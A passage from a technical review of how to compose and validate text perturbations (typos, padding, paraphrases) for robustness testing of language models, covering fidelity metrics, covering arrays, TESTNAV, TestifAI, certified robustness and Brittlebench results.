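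The experts' agreement points to an even higher rejection rate. They gave the same label in 89.2 percent of comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.714, which for a yes-or-no question implies that they rejected about a quarter of the pairs. The two estimates conflict, so some of the statistics may also cover other things the experts recorded, such as the type of error. Neither estimate supports treating 99.8 percent as a human judgment. The difference matters for stacking, since five independent steps would leave 99 percent of texts valid at 99.8 percent per step, but only 73 percent at 94 percent per step.

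For perturber, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same. As a control, he included perturbations that change the content, such as hidden instructions. These scored 0.15, so the judge could distinguish them from perturbations meant to preserve meaning. Formatting, normalization (such as changing the style of quotation marks) and padding scored 1.00, and word-level edits scored 0.74. Character-level edits, added context and rewrites of JSON schemas (descriptions of data formats) scored low.

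The different standards explain part of the gap. Adding "I'm really eager to know" to a question about the capital of France changes the message but not the answer. Tran's judge tends to count such additions against a perturbation, but they would meet the Brittlebench standard.

The choice of perturbations explains some of the remaining gap. Brittlebench's judged sample contained only word-level edits, so perturber's 0.74 for that family is a fairer comparison than its overall 0.67, and it reduces the gap from about 33 points to 26. The other 26 points could come from the stricter standard, the weaker judge, the particular edits or the input texts, and the published results can't separate these causes. Tran used only six input texts, so one unusual text could noticeably change a family's score. Asking the same judge both questions about the same pairs would show how much the standard matters.

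Tran's explanation of the low character-level score is unconvincing. He says these edits change the surface "while a reader recovers the same meaning", but a good judge should then answer "same". More likely, the judge has the weakness the perturbations are meant to expose. Replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones doesn't change what a human sees, but it gives a language model very different tokens. A model judge may reject such a text because it can't read the altered words, so humans should validate these perturbations.

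The judge can also accept rewrites that change the meaning. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question.

### What automatic scores miss

Testers often use automatic fidelity scores because they are much cheaper than human ratings. Gui and colleagues include five in TextFlint to filter out bad texts: perplexity, the share of words replaced, edit distance, embedding similarity and BLEU. Two other common scores, chrF and BERTScore, were developed to evaluate machine-generated text.

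| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How many characters changed | A tiny edit that reverses the meaning |
| chrF | Overlap in short sequences of characters | The same, and it penalizes good synonyms |
| Embedding similarity | How close the vectors for two texts are | Negation, timing and severity |
| BERTScore | How well each token matches its closest counterpart in the other text | One crucial word among many good matches |
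| Perplexity | How improbable a text is to a language model | Whether the text still says what the original said |

Changing "a" to "no" in "The patient had a heart attack" takes two character edits and reverses the meaning, while replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" takes at least nine and preserves it. Edit distance and chrF therefore rate the reversed sentence as closer to the original. Embeddings aren't reliable either. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. Perplexity doesn't help much because all of these sentences are fluent.

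A high average cosine similarity between original and perturbed questions is weak evidence that their meaning is intact, because a question could still score high after its "greater than" has become unreadable. Romanou and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.962, excluding paraphrases, and treat this as a sign that the meaning is also largely the same from the model's "perspective".

Chen and colleagues tested several filters by sorting texts into five levels of predicted validity and checking whether their annotators accepted more texts at each higher level. Filters based on grammar, sentence similarity and perplexity gave inconsistent trends, while the degree of perturbation gave a more consistent one. However, at a degree of 0.3, the annotators accepted every text with changed inflections but only 20 percent of those with synonym swaps. A text that combines both perturbations has no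 single degree, so this filter doesn't apply to composed tests.

Stacking perturbations also makes it harder to use a fixed threshold for edit distance or perplexity, because one perturbation can hide the damage done by another. A paraphrase changes so many characters that a later typo in a crucial number hardly affects the edit distance. Typos can raise perplexity so much that a nonsensical synonym no longer makes a noticeable difference.

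Entailment models, built for natural language inference, are a better check for rewordings. Alkaeed and colleagues required the original and the rewording to entail each other, which would rule out "A woman plays an instrument" as a rewording of "A woman plays the violin". At least two of three models had to give entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions, and contradiction a low probability.

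Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the filter, and a clinician accepted 1,761 of those. The clinician didn't review the 224 that failed, so nobody knows how many good rewordings the filter removed. An entailment model may also handle misspelled text poorly, for the same reason that a model judge may. If a stack ends with typos, it would be sensible to run the entailment model before adding them and have people check the final version.

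Tran combines a judge with edit distance because a perturbation that leaves the text unchanged would get a perfect same-meaning rate. He chose edit distance over embedding similarity because similarity correlated more strongly with the judge's verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.57 compared with −0.37 for edit distance. He calls edit distance "nearly orthogonal" to the judge, which overstates their independence, but the pairing is still sensible. For stacks, the tester should measure the distance after every step, because a large change in the final text doesn't show that each perturbation contributed to it.

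### Is unnatural text a fair test?

Many texts that fail a naturalness check resemble what people write. Chen and colleagues cite a review with the misspellings "chancs" and "takke". A filter based on perplexity or similarity might remove it, although a real user could have typed it and any reader would understand it. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the common requirement that perturbations be hard to notice and ask whether the text simulates real input well.

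This reply is convincing about naturalness. A test of robustness to typos can't exclude every text that looks misspelled. Attackers have even less reason to write well. You and Lowd note that spammers already rewrite messages with automatic tools and use HTML tricks to hide suspicious words. An odd-looking message can still deceive its recipient, so a spam filter should be able to catch it.

But the reply doesn't justify a wrong label. If an attack turns "bad" into "good", "negative" is the wrong expected answer, even though a spammer or an ordinary user could write the result. Some attackers also need their text to look normal. You and Lowd point out that a grammar checker may easily detect character-level attacks, so a defence that blocks obvious misspellings could stop these attacks before they reach the model.

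A tester who stacks perturbations also has to consider whether the changes would occur together. A hurried user could easily write in capitals and make typos, but few users would rewrite a question in academic language and then replace its letters with digits. Although each of those last two changes may be realistic alone, a tester would learn little about ordinary use by combining them. The combination may still be a reasonable test against attackers, who can combine any changes that work.

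### How to validate a whole stack

These steps check the final text directly, so they don't depend on an assumption that errors are independent.

1. Choose the standard before looking at results. An accuracy test needs the gold answer to be right. A test that compares a model's answers without gold labels needs the relevant meaning to stay the same. Naturalness matters if the test is supposed to represent ordinary users.

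2. Save the text after every step, and record whether the step changed anything. Texts on which a step did nothing belong to a different, smaller stack.

3. Draw a random sample of final texts for each configuration and sequence, including texts that the model got right. Checking only the failures makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100 texts, and 15 of those failures are invalid. Removing only these leaves 15 failures in 85 texts, or 18 percent. If 20 of the 70 passes are also invalid, the correct rate is 15 in 65, or 23 percent.

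4. Have people do the task using only the final text. A rater who can see the original will find a badly damaged version easier to read. Other raters should answer the clean versions, so that the tester can separate damage from ordinary human error. If the questions are too hard for the raters, an expert can instead check whether the final text still supports the gold answer.

5. Show the raters the original as well, and ask separately whether the meaning is the same and whether a real user or attacker might write the final text.

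6. Sample enough texts to support the claim. If raters find no invalid labels in n texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Sixty clean texts are therefore enough to rule out an error rate much above 5 percent, but 35 leave room for about 8 percent.

7. Use a model judge for the remaining texts only after testing it on ones that people rejected. Overall agreement is a poor guide when most texts are valid, because a judge that approves everything would agree with people 94 percent of the time if they rejected 6 percent. Adding some deliberately spoiled texts, as Romanou and colleagues did when people rated their paraphrases, gives the judge enough bad cases to find.

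8. Trace each invalid text back through its saved versions to find where it went wrong. The cause may be a fault in the software, and Tran's meaning checks exposed two in perturber. If it is a bad combination, such as typos in rare synonyms, the tester can protect the affected words or drop that combination, then draw a new sample and check again.

9. Report the share of valid texts next to the model's score, and give the score on the valid texts alone. If only some of the texts have been checked, the score should come from that random sample, with a margin of error that reflects its size.

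## How many combinations are there, and which are worth running?

Checking whether a single configuration is valid can take hours of human work, and even a small set of perturbations has more configurations than most testers can run. They have to choose a few, and the choice affects which failures they can find.

### Counting the configurations

With n perturbations at ℓ levels each, including level 0, there are ℓⁿ configurations. Four perturbations at six levels give 6⁴ = 1,296. If the order of the perturbations also matters, a configuration with k active perturbations has k! versions.

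| Active perturbations | Configurations | Counting every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 15,000 |
| Total | 1,296 | 18,321 |

About 87 percent of the configurations have three or four active perturbations. A model's average score over the whole grid therefore mostly reflects its performance on texts with that many perturbations, however rare such texts are in practice.

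A large catalogue has far more combinations. The 68 entries in Tran's catalogue give 68 × 67 = 4,556 ordered pairs and 4,556 × 66 = 300,696 ordered triples if no perturbation is repeated. A few of these aren't real stacks, because one family is a control that returns the text unchanged. These counts assume one severity level per perturbation. With five levels each, there are 113,900 ordered pairs.

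Producing the texts is fast. Tran's deterministic perturbations take a median of 23.8 microseconds per call, and at that speed a computer could apply all 4,556 pairs to 1,000 questions in under four minutes. Running the model would take much longer, about five days for the pairs and almost a year for the triples at ten answers a second.

### More cases from the same texts

Gui and colleagues made TextFlint's 6,903 transformed datasets from 24 original datasets covering 12 tasks, an average of about 288 each. They tested 95 models and systems in over 67,000 evaluations. These evaluations provide a lot of evidence about different transformations, but the texts come from only 24 datasets. If a review in one of the original datasets has the wrong label, the error can recur in hundreds of derived datasets.

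A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little the extra versions can add. Suppose a tester makes m versions of each of n texts, and the model's results on two versions of the same text have correlation ρ. The results are then about as informative as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 1,000 reviews with 100 versions each and ρ = 0.5, this is about 1,980 cases, not 100,000. More versions can never raise it above n/ρ, which is 2,000 here.

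Extra versions of each text are still useful for finding rare failures. Testing two configurations on the same texts also makes the comparison between them more precise, because both are tested on the same hard texts. But predicting how the model will do on new texts requires testing it on more texts.

The worst of many configurations may score low partly by chance, as in the search for harmful prompt edits. At 90 percent accuracy on 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. If all 1,296 configurations were equally harmful and their sampling errors were independent, the lowest score would still be about three points below the average. Testing every configuration on the same texts reduces this effect, but the worst configuration still needs a rerun on fresh texts.

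### Pairwise covering arrays

Software testers have long used pairwise covering arrays to choose a few combinations out of many. A pairwise covering array is a list of runs in which, for any two factors, every pair of settings appears at least once. Four runs are enough for the synonym, typo and case rules if each is either off or on.

| Synonym, typo, case | Text |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | A charming film with a great cast. |
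| (0, 1, 1) | A CHARMING FIML WITH A GREAT CAST. |
| (1, 0, 1) | A CHARMING MOVIE WITH A GREAT CAST. |
| (1, 1, 0) | A charming movei with a great cast. |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of off and on, although half of the eight possible configurations are missing.

With four perturbations at six levels each, any two perturbations have 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of levels. Each run covers one of those pairs, so the array needs at least 36 runs. An array with exactly 36 runs would solve Euler's puzzle of arranging 36 officers, of six ranks and six regiments, in a square where each row and column has every rank and every regiment once. Gaston Tarry proved in 1901 that this is impossible. The smallest array has 37 runs, which takes 37,000 model queries on 1,000 texts, compared with about 1.3 million for all 1,296 combinations.

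Those 37 runs can miss failures that occur only when three perturbations are at particular levels. Choosing three of the four perturbations and a level for each gives 864 combinations. Each run covers four of them, so the 37 runs cover at most 148, or 17 percent. Covering all 864 takes 216 runs. To do this, the tester runs every combination of levels for the first three perturbations and sets the fourth's level to the remainder when the sum of those three levels is divided by six.

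A covering array also ignores the order in which settings are applied. If the tester runs each row once in the normal order and once in reverse, every pair of settings occurs in both orders, for a total of 74 runs.

The more serious problem for text is that covering arrays save runs by applying many changes at once. If each of the 68 perturbations in Tran's catalogue can be on or off, ten runs are enough to cover every pair. But the standard array of that size turns on an average of 34 perturbations per run, and hardly anyone could read the resulting text. Even with four perturbations, most runs that contain a given pair also contain a third or fourth change, so it is hard to tell which changes caused a low score. Pairwise arrays are therefore best for a quick screen of a few mild perturbations.

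The TestifAI paper, by Arif and colleagues, describes several uses of combinatorial testing on neural networks. For example, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested pairs of changes, such as blur and brightness, on driving images in 2021. Other researchers combined neuron activations or hidden features of the input. None of these examples combines perturbations of text. Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors, which is doubtful when every added edit makes a text harder to read.

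### TESTNAV's two objectives

A covering array treats all pairs of settings as equally important. Arif and colleagues designed TESTNAV to look for configurations that do a lot of damage to the model's performance but little to the text. For a configuration θ, it calculates

loss(θ) = max(score on clean texts − score on perturbed texts, 0)

fidelity(θ) = similarity of the perturbed texts to the clean ones.

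One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The configurations that no other dominates form the Pareto front. In this invented example, the levels are for synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation.

| Configuration | Accuracy lost (points) | Fidelity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.95 | Yes |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.90 | No, (0, 1, 0, 1) is better on both |
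| (1, 3, 0, 0) | 9 | 0.84 | Yes |
| (5, 2, 0, 0) | 9 | 0.60 | No, (1, 3, 0, 0) does equal damage at higher fidelity |
| (3, 5, 1, 2) | 14 | 0.55 | Yes |

The tester can choose among the trade-offs on the Pareto front instead of getting a single worst case. TESTNAV approximates the front with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from 2002.

1. It draws 110 configurations at random, runs the model on the whole test set under each one, and records loss and fidelity.
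2. It mixes the levels of pairs of configurations and randomly changes some of the results, rounding to whole levels. From (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0, 0) it might produce (0, 3, 0, 1), then change the first level to get (1, 3, 0, 1).
3. It runs the model on any new configurations and reuses saved results for the rest.
4. It sorts the old and new configurations together. Those that no other dominates come first, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on.
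5. It keeps the best 110. If the last group doesn't fit, it prefers configurations whose loss and fidelity are far from those of their neighbours, so that the search covers the whole range of trade-offs.
6. It returns to step 2 until it reaches a set budget.

Arif and colleagues tested TESTNAV on four benchmarks, each with four perturbations at six levels.

| Benchmark | Size | Model | Score on clean inputs |
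|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 10,000 | CaiT-S36 | 86.7% |
| Quora Question Pairs (duplicate questions) | 1,000 | RoBERTa-base | 91.2% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 164 | CodeGen-2B-mono | 23.2% |
| MBPP (programming problems) | 974 | CodeGen-2B-mono | 31.9% |

They ran all 1,296 configurations on each benchmark to find the true front. On the question pairs, with chrF as the fidelity score, the front has 13 configurations, and 11 of them have two or more active perturbations. A tester who tried only single perturbations would have missed those 11. But any one configuration is more likely to be on the front if it has a single perturbation, since 2 of the 20 single-perturbation configurations are on it (10 percent), compared with 11 of the 1,275 with two or more (0.9 percent).

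### Does the search beat simpler methods?

Arif and colleagues compared TESTNAV with three other methods. Random search tries configurations in random order. Greedy search moves one level at a time towards a better score, and a genetic algorithm evolves configurations as TESTNAV does. Greedy search and the genetic algorithm both combine the objectives into one score, the smaller of loss and fidelity.

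Each method's score is the share of the front it had found after each new configuration, averaged over the search. A method that found the whole front immediately would score almost 1, and random search scores about 0.5.

The last column below is calculated from the published make-up of each front, not measured by Arif and colleagues. It gives the expected score for a tester who runs all single perturbations first, then all pairs, then all triples, then all sets of four, in random order within each group.

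| Benchmark and fidelity score | Front, by number of active perturbations (1, 2, 3, 4) | TESTNAV | Best of the other three methods | Fewest perturbations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 9, 12, 4, 2 | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, KID | 4, 7, 14, 2 | 0.686 | 0.552 | 0.75 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 2, 7, 2, 2 | 0.646 | 0.693 | 0.79 |
| Question pairs, BERTScore | 2, 7, 1, 2 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
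| HumanEval, chrF | 2, 3, 12, 3 | 0.729 | 0.753 | 0.68 |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | 3, 9, 5, 0 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.86 |
| MBPP, chrF | 1, 5, 13, 5 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.65 |
| MBPP, BERTScore | 7, 12, 5, 6 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.76 |

TESTNAV has the best score of the four published methods in only three of the eight rows, and in neither row for question pairs. Starting with the fewest perturbations beats all four methods in six rows, without a search algorithm. Arif and colleagues argue that such fixed rules are ineffective because fidelity doesn't always fall as perturbations are added. Fidelity seems to fall often enough for this rule to work well on most of these benchmarks.

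Their own ablations also support this. A search for loss alone scored between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random, presumably because it selected the most heavily damaged texts. A search for fidelity alone scored between 0.612 and 0.771. TESTNAV never scored above 0.730, so the fidelity search must have beaten it at least once, and the fidelity search can be run without the model's answers. Arif and colleagues conclude that both objectives are necessary, but most of the benefit seems to come from fidelity.

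TESTNAV is more useful when the tester wants the complete front. It found every configuration on the front up to 2.15 times faster than the baselines that also found them all. But it had to run between 35.8 and 89.3 percent of the grid, or roughly 460 to 1,160 configurations. A tester who hasn't run the whole grid also can't tell when the front is complete.

The comparison probably makes TESTNAV look somewhat better than it is, because Arif and colleagues chose its settings by trying 64 combinations on the same four benchmarks they used for the evaluation. The "true" front also depends partly on chance, especially on HumanEval, where the code model solves only about 38 of the clean problems. The loss can take at most about 39 values there, and one more solved problem could change which configurations are on the front.

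The text results come from RoBERTa-base, a small classifier from 2019, so they are weak evidence of which combinations would harm a current language model. TESTNAV also uses a single fixed sequence and only preset severity levels. The configurations it finds still need a validity check, because a fidelity score can stay high when an edit reverses the correct answer.

### Predicting larger stacks from smaller ones

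TestifAI uses the "fewest first" approach. It runs each perturbation alone and every pair, then uses those results to predict the model's accuracy under larger combinations. With three perturbations at six levels, it runs 91 of the 216 configurations and predicts the other 125. With four, it runs 171 and predicts 1,125.

If perturbations act independently, a simple formula might be enough. Arif and colleagues multiply the accuracies, so 0.9 under one perturbation and 0.8 under another give 0.72 under both. But this is right only if the model's clean accuracy is 100 percent. On the question pairs, clean accuracy is 91.2 percent, so two perturbations that had no effect would each leave it at 91.2, and the formula would wrongly predict 83.2 for both together. The product should be divided by the clean accuracy:

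r₁₂ = r₁ × r₂ / r₀.

TestifAI trains a random forest (a set of decision trees) on the measured results instead of relying on independence. Each training example pairs a configuration with whether the language model got one perturbed input right. A user can then ask for the average accuracy in part of the grid, such as all configurations with at least three typos and at most one synonym.

Arif and colleagues report an overall error below 7 percent on four image benchmarks and the question pairs. Over 90 percent of the predictions for individual configurations were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy, although these include the configurations used for training. In the hardest test, all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, a region where the forest had no training data. The largest error there was 10.9 points, too large for comparing two models with similar scores.

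The forest is weak in this region because a decision tree predicts by averaging the training results in the same part of the grid, and all of these have at most two active perturbations. A tree can't predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data, so it will overestimate the model's accuracy whenever a third perturbation lowers it below that level. Using 100 trees doesn't help much, because Arif and colleagues gave every tree the same data and choice of features, which makes the trees nearly identical. They also call positive errors pessimistic, but they define error as predicted minus measured accuracy, so a positive error means the prediction was too optimistic.

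The more convincing result is that, for a given number of training tests, a forest made better predictions when trained on singles and pairs first than when trained on randomly chosen configurations. Arif and colleagues recommend adding some tests with three perturbations if the tester suspects effects that don't appear in pairs. Adding some seems sensible even without that suspicion, since the tester has no other way to find out whether such effects exist.

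### A small plan for four perturbations

A tester can reduce the number of runs most by using fewer severity levels. With three levels (off, mild and severe), four perturbations have 81 configurations instead of 1,296. Testing the clean text, each perturbation alone and every pair, at both severities, takes 1 + 8 + 24 = 33 runs, or 57 if the tester applies each pair in both orders. On 1,000 texts, 57 runs take 57,000 queries.

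The remaining 48 configurations have three or four active perturbations. Running a random dozen of them shows whether predictions from the smaller stacks are accurate. If they are, there is little reason to run the rest. Otherwise, the remaining budget is best spent on the stacks that gave surprising results, starting with those that leave the text readable. A full search like TESTNAV makes more sense when the exact severity levels matter and the model is cheap to run.

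### Proving robustness instead of sampling

All of these methods leave some texts untested. For some models, a tester can instead prove that no text in a defined set changes the answer.

The first step is to define the set precisely. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, introduced a small language for this. Each transformation has a rule for what it can match and a rule for what it can put there instead. A specification

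S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

allows each transformation Tᵢ up to δᵢ times. For example, if a tester may delete "to" or "the" once and replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" once, "to the movie" has 3 × 3 = 9 versions, including the original.

The edits can't overlap, which makes the sequence irrelevant but again excludes compositions such as "movei".

For small sets, a computer can try every version. Zhang and colleagues did this for a word-level film review classifier and compared the results with those of HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. The table gives the percentage of reviews that a normally trained classifier got right when each kind of edit could occur up to twice.

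| Edits allowed | Clean text | Under HotFlip | Under every possible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stopwords, swap synonyms | 82.4 | 68.9 | 64.4 |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | 82.4 | 55.8 | 47.9 |
| All three | 82.4 | 54.8 | 42.4 |

The attack overestimated robustness by 4.5 and 7.9 points with two kinds of edit, and by 12.4 points with all three. These figures are for one small classifier, but they show how an attack can miss more failures as the number of combinations grows.

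Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Four character deletions and one keyboard substitution in a 300-character text can produce more than 20 billion versions. A3T, a 2020 method, trains models to resist these combinations by searching over some edits and approximating the others, but it doesn't prove that the models are robust.

In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) produced proofs of robustness with a method called ARC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. ARC saves work by reusing the states that different versions of a text share. For "to the movie" and "to the film", it calculates the state after "to the" only once.

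ARC also checks many versions of the input at once by replacing numbers with intervals. Suppose the network represents "movie" as 0.10 and "film" as 0.15. ARC passes the interval [0.10, 0.15] through the network and calculates the range of possible results at each step. If the final score for "positive" must be between 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5, no allowed edit can change the label.

A range of 0.4 to 0.9 is inconclusive, because some version of the text may actually fail or the range may be too wide. For example, ARC merges the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12] into [1, 12], which includes values that no actual text produces. Merging loses precision, but for a fixed set of allowed edits, it keeps the work proportional to the length of the text, while the number of versions grows much faster.

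ARC works for LSTMs, including versions that read a text in both directions or read a sentence as a tree. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extends the approach to decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most large language models. Its key result is that such a Transformer with one layer is equivalent to a recurrent network with two. Large language models have dozens of layers, and the intervals tend to widen at each one, so a proof of this kind is much harder for them. Testers of those models still have to choose which combinations to run.

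## How sensitive are current models, and how should the results be reported?

To tell whether a stack of perturbations does unusual harm, a tester needs to know how much harm each perturbation does alone. Gui and colleagues found in 2021 that single perturbations could do a great deal. Nearly all the models they tested with TextFlint did much worse on the transformed texts, and BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50 percent on tasks such as named-entity recognition, natural language inference and judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a product.

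These results are now old, and the figure is ambiguous because it could be a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. A model whose accuracy falls from 80 percent to 38 percent has lost more than half of its accuracy but only 42 percentage points. The tests also included transformations designed to expose the weaknesses of a particular task, so the drop doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary noise.

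### Brittlebench's design

The broadest recent measurements come from Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues published in March 2026. The figures here are from its October 23, 2026 revision. Earlier versions had different headline numbers, and Tran still quotes one of them, a largest drop of 12 percent.

The main experiments use six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. They cover eight models and 15 perturbations in four groups.

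- Word-level edits are typos, deleted stopwords, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation and random runs of spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the syntax or anything that leaves the meaning intact.

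Each perturbation runs once per question, but one run can make many edits. The typo rule has a probability of 0.5 for each word and 0.5 for each character. Taken literally, that changes about a quarter of all characters, far more than most people mistype.

The models may reason before they answer, but they must put the letter of their answer in a marked field, which is the only part a filter reads. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

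### What one perturbation costs

The table gives clean accuracy in percent and losses in percentage points. Both are averaged over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. The loss for each group comes from its most harmful perturbation. The last column is the mean loss over all 15 perturbations, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Mean of all 15 |
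|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
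| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Every model, large or small, loses between 6 and 10 points to its worst word-level edit. Typos, deleted stopwords and runs of spaces cause most of the loss, while spaces around punctuation barely affect most models. Paraphrases do little harm to any model except GPT-5, and they improve the accuracy of both Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase by a language model may make a question easier by standardizing its wording.

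The headline drop of "up to 21%" is the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B loses under the quotation-mark perturbation. This is the largest drop for the least robust model, which loses 4.7 points on average. Judging by the table, a typical perturbation lowers a model's score by about 1.5 to 5 points.

The largest drops may also reflect the answer format more than the questions. With quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scores 21.9 percent, about what it would get by picking one of four letters at random. When the prompt includes worked examples, it scores 10.7 percent, far below chance, so many of the failures are probably answers that the filter couldn't read. Such failures matter to a company whose software relies on the answer field, but they don't show that quotation marks keep the model from working out the answer. Counting unreadable answers separately would distinguish them from wrong ones.

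GPT-5's results are also odd because all 12 perturbations other than padding lower its score by at least 3.5 points. Even spaces around punctuation lower it by 3.7, compared with 0.2 for Claude. The model may be this sensitive when it reasons very little, but the unperturbed and padded runs could also have differed from the others in some setting. A second unperturbed run would help to rule that out. GPT-5's unperturbed score is also below that of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, so this setup doesn't represent GPT-5 at full strength.

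The confidence intervals are wide. For example, GPT-5's word-level loss of 9.3 points has a 95 percent interval from 4.1 to 17.2. Romanou and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the six benchmarks, so the intervals mainly reflect how much the loss varies between benchmarks and don't separately account for noise within each one.

Tasks with free-form answers gave more extreme results. On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models copied the errors into their programs, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which does not run. This is a failure if the user wants working code from a messy request. But when the edit breaks code that the model has to continue, it is unclear whether the model is expected to repair it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's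 score by 44.6 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5, while added context raised Llama's score by 11.8.

The two closed models date from 2025, so these results are a baseline for that generation and may not hold for the newest models of late 2026.

### Rankings of models

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation. A single perturbation changed the ranking in 63 percent of cases. Tran describes this as a reversal between two models in 63 percent of cases, which is a much stronger claim, because the ranking changes if even one of the 15 pairs of models swaps places.

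Rank correlations show the size of the changes better. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, equivalent to about one and a half such swaps, and 0.63 for line breaks, which is a substantial reordering.

Some models would swap ranks even without any perturbation. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are less than two points apart on average, so they could easily change places by chance on a small benchmark. The 63 percent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of rankings that change when the same models answer the clean questions twice, or answer two random halves of a benchmark.

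### What makes a model more or less sensitive?

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (August 2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues looked for causes of prompt sensitivity inside the models. They tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators, and measured how much each template changed the effects of groups of words on the model's output. They call these effects "interactions", meaning interactions between words in one text, not between perturbations.

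In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. To isolate their joint effect, the method masks words and records the model's score v for the right answer:

I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither).

If the four scores were 2.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the joint effect would be 1.4. The sensitivity score compares each sizeable effect under two templates, dividing the difference by the average magnitude. It ranges from 0, when no effect changes, to 2, when every effect reverses sign.

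Four factors were associated with lower sensitivity: instruction tuning, larger size, a dense architecture and worked examples in the prompt. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The first worked example usually helped most. All four factors mainly stabilized effects involving few words, and the effects of large groups of words remained unstable.

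The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so even the most stable one looks very unstable. A single effect would score 1.27 if it were about 4.5 times as large under one template as under the other. Yet in examples where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the sizeable effects were unstable. Much of the instability that the score measures therefore doesn't change the answer, although models with higher scores did tend to answer less consistently. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a question with 13 words, including the options, has 2¹³ = 8,192 masked versions for each template.

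Brittlebench only partly supports these findings. Within each model family, typos lowered the scores of larger models slightly less. The drops for the three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points. But quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B's. Adding worked examples increased the drop from typos from 7.5 to 18.3 points for Qwen3-32B but reduced it for all three Llama models. The two studies change different parts of the prompt and measure different things, so both could be right. Developers still shouldn't assume that a larger model or a few examples will solve the problem.

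Step-by-step reasoning helps less than it first seems to. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on questions altered with typos, deleted stopwords and runs of spaces. They excluded questions for which the answer-extraction filter found no answer.

| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Loss in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 | 35% |
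| With reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 | 34% |

Reasoning improves the model's accuracy here without clearly improving its robustness. Perturbations increase its errors by about a third with or without reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the model slightly more robust because the loss is 0.41 points smaller, but the same proportional increase produces a smaller loss when the model makes fewer errors to begin with.

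### Splitting the variance

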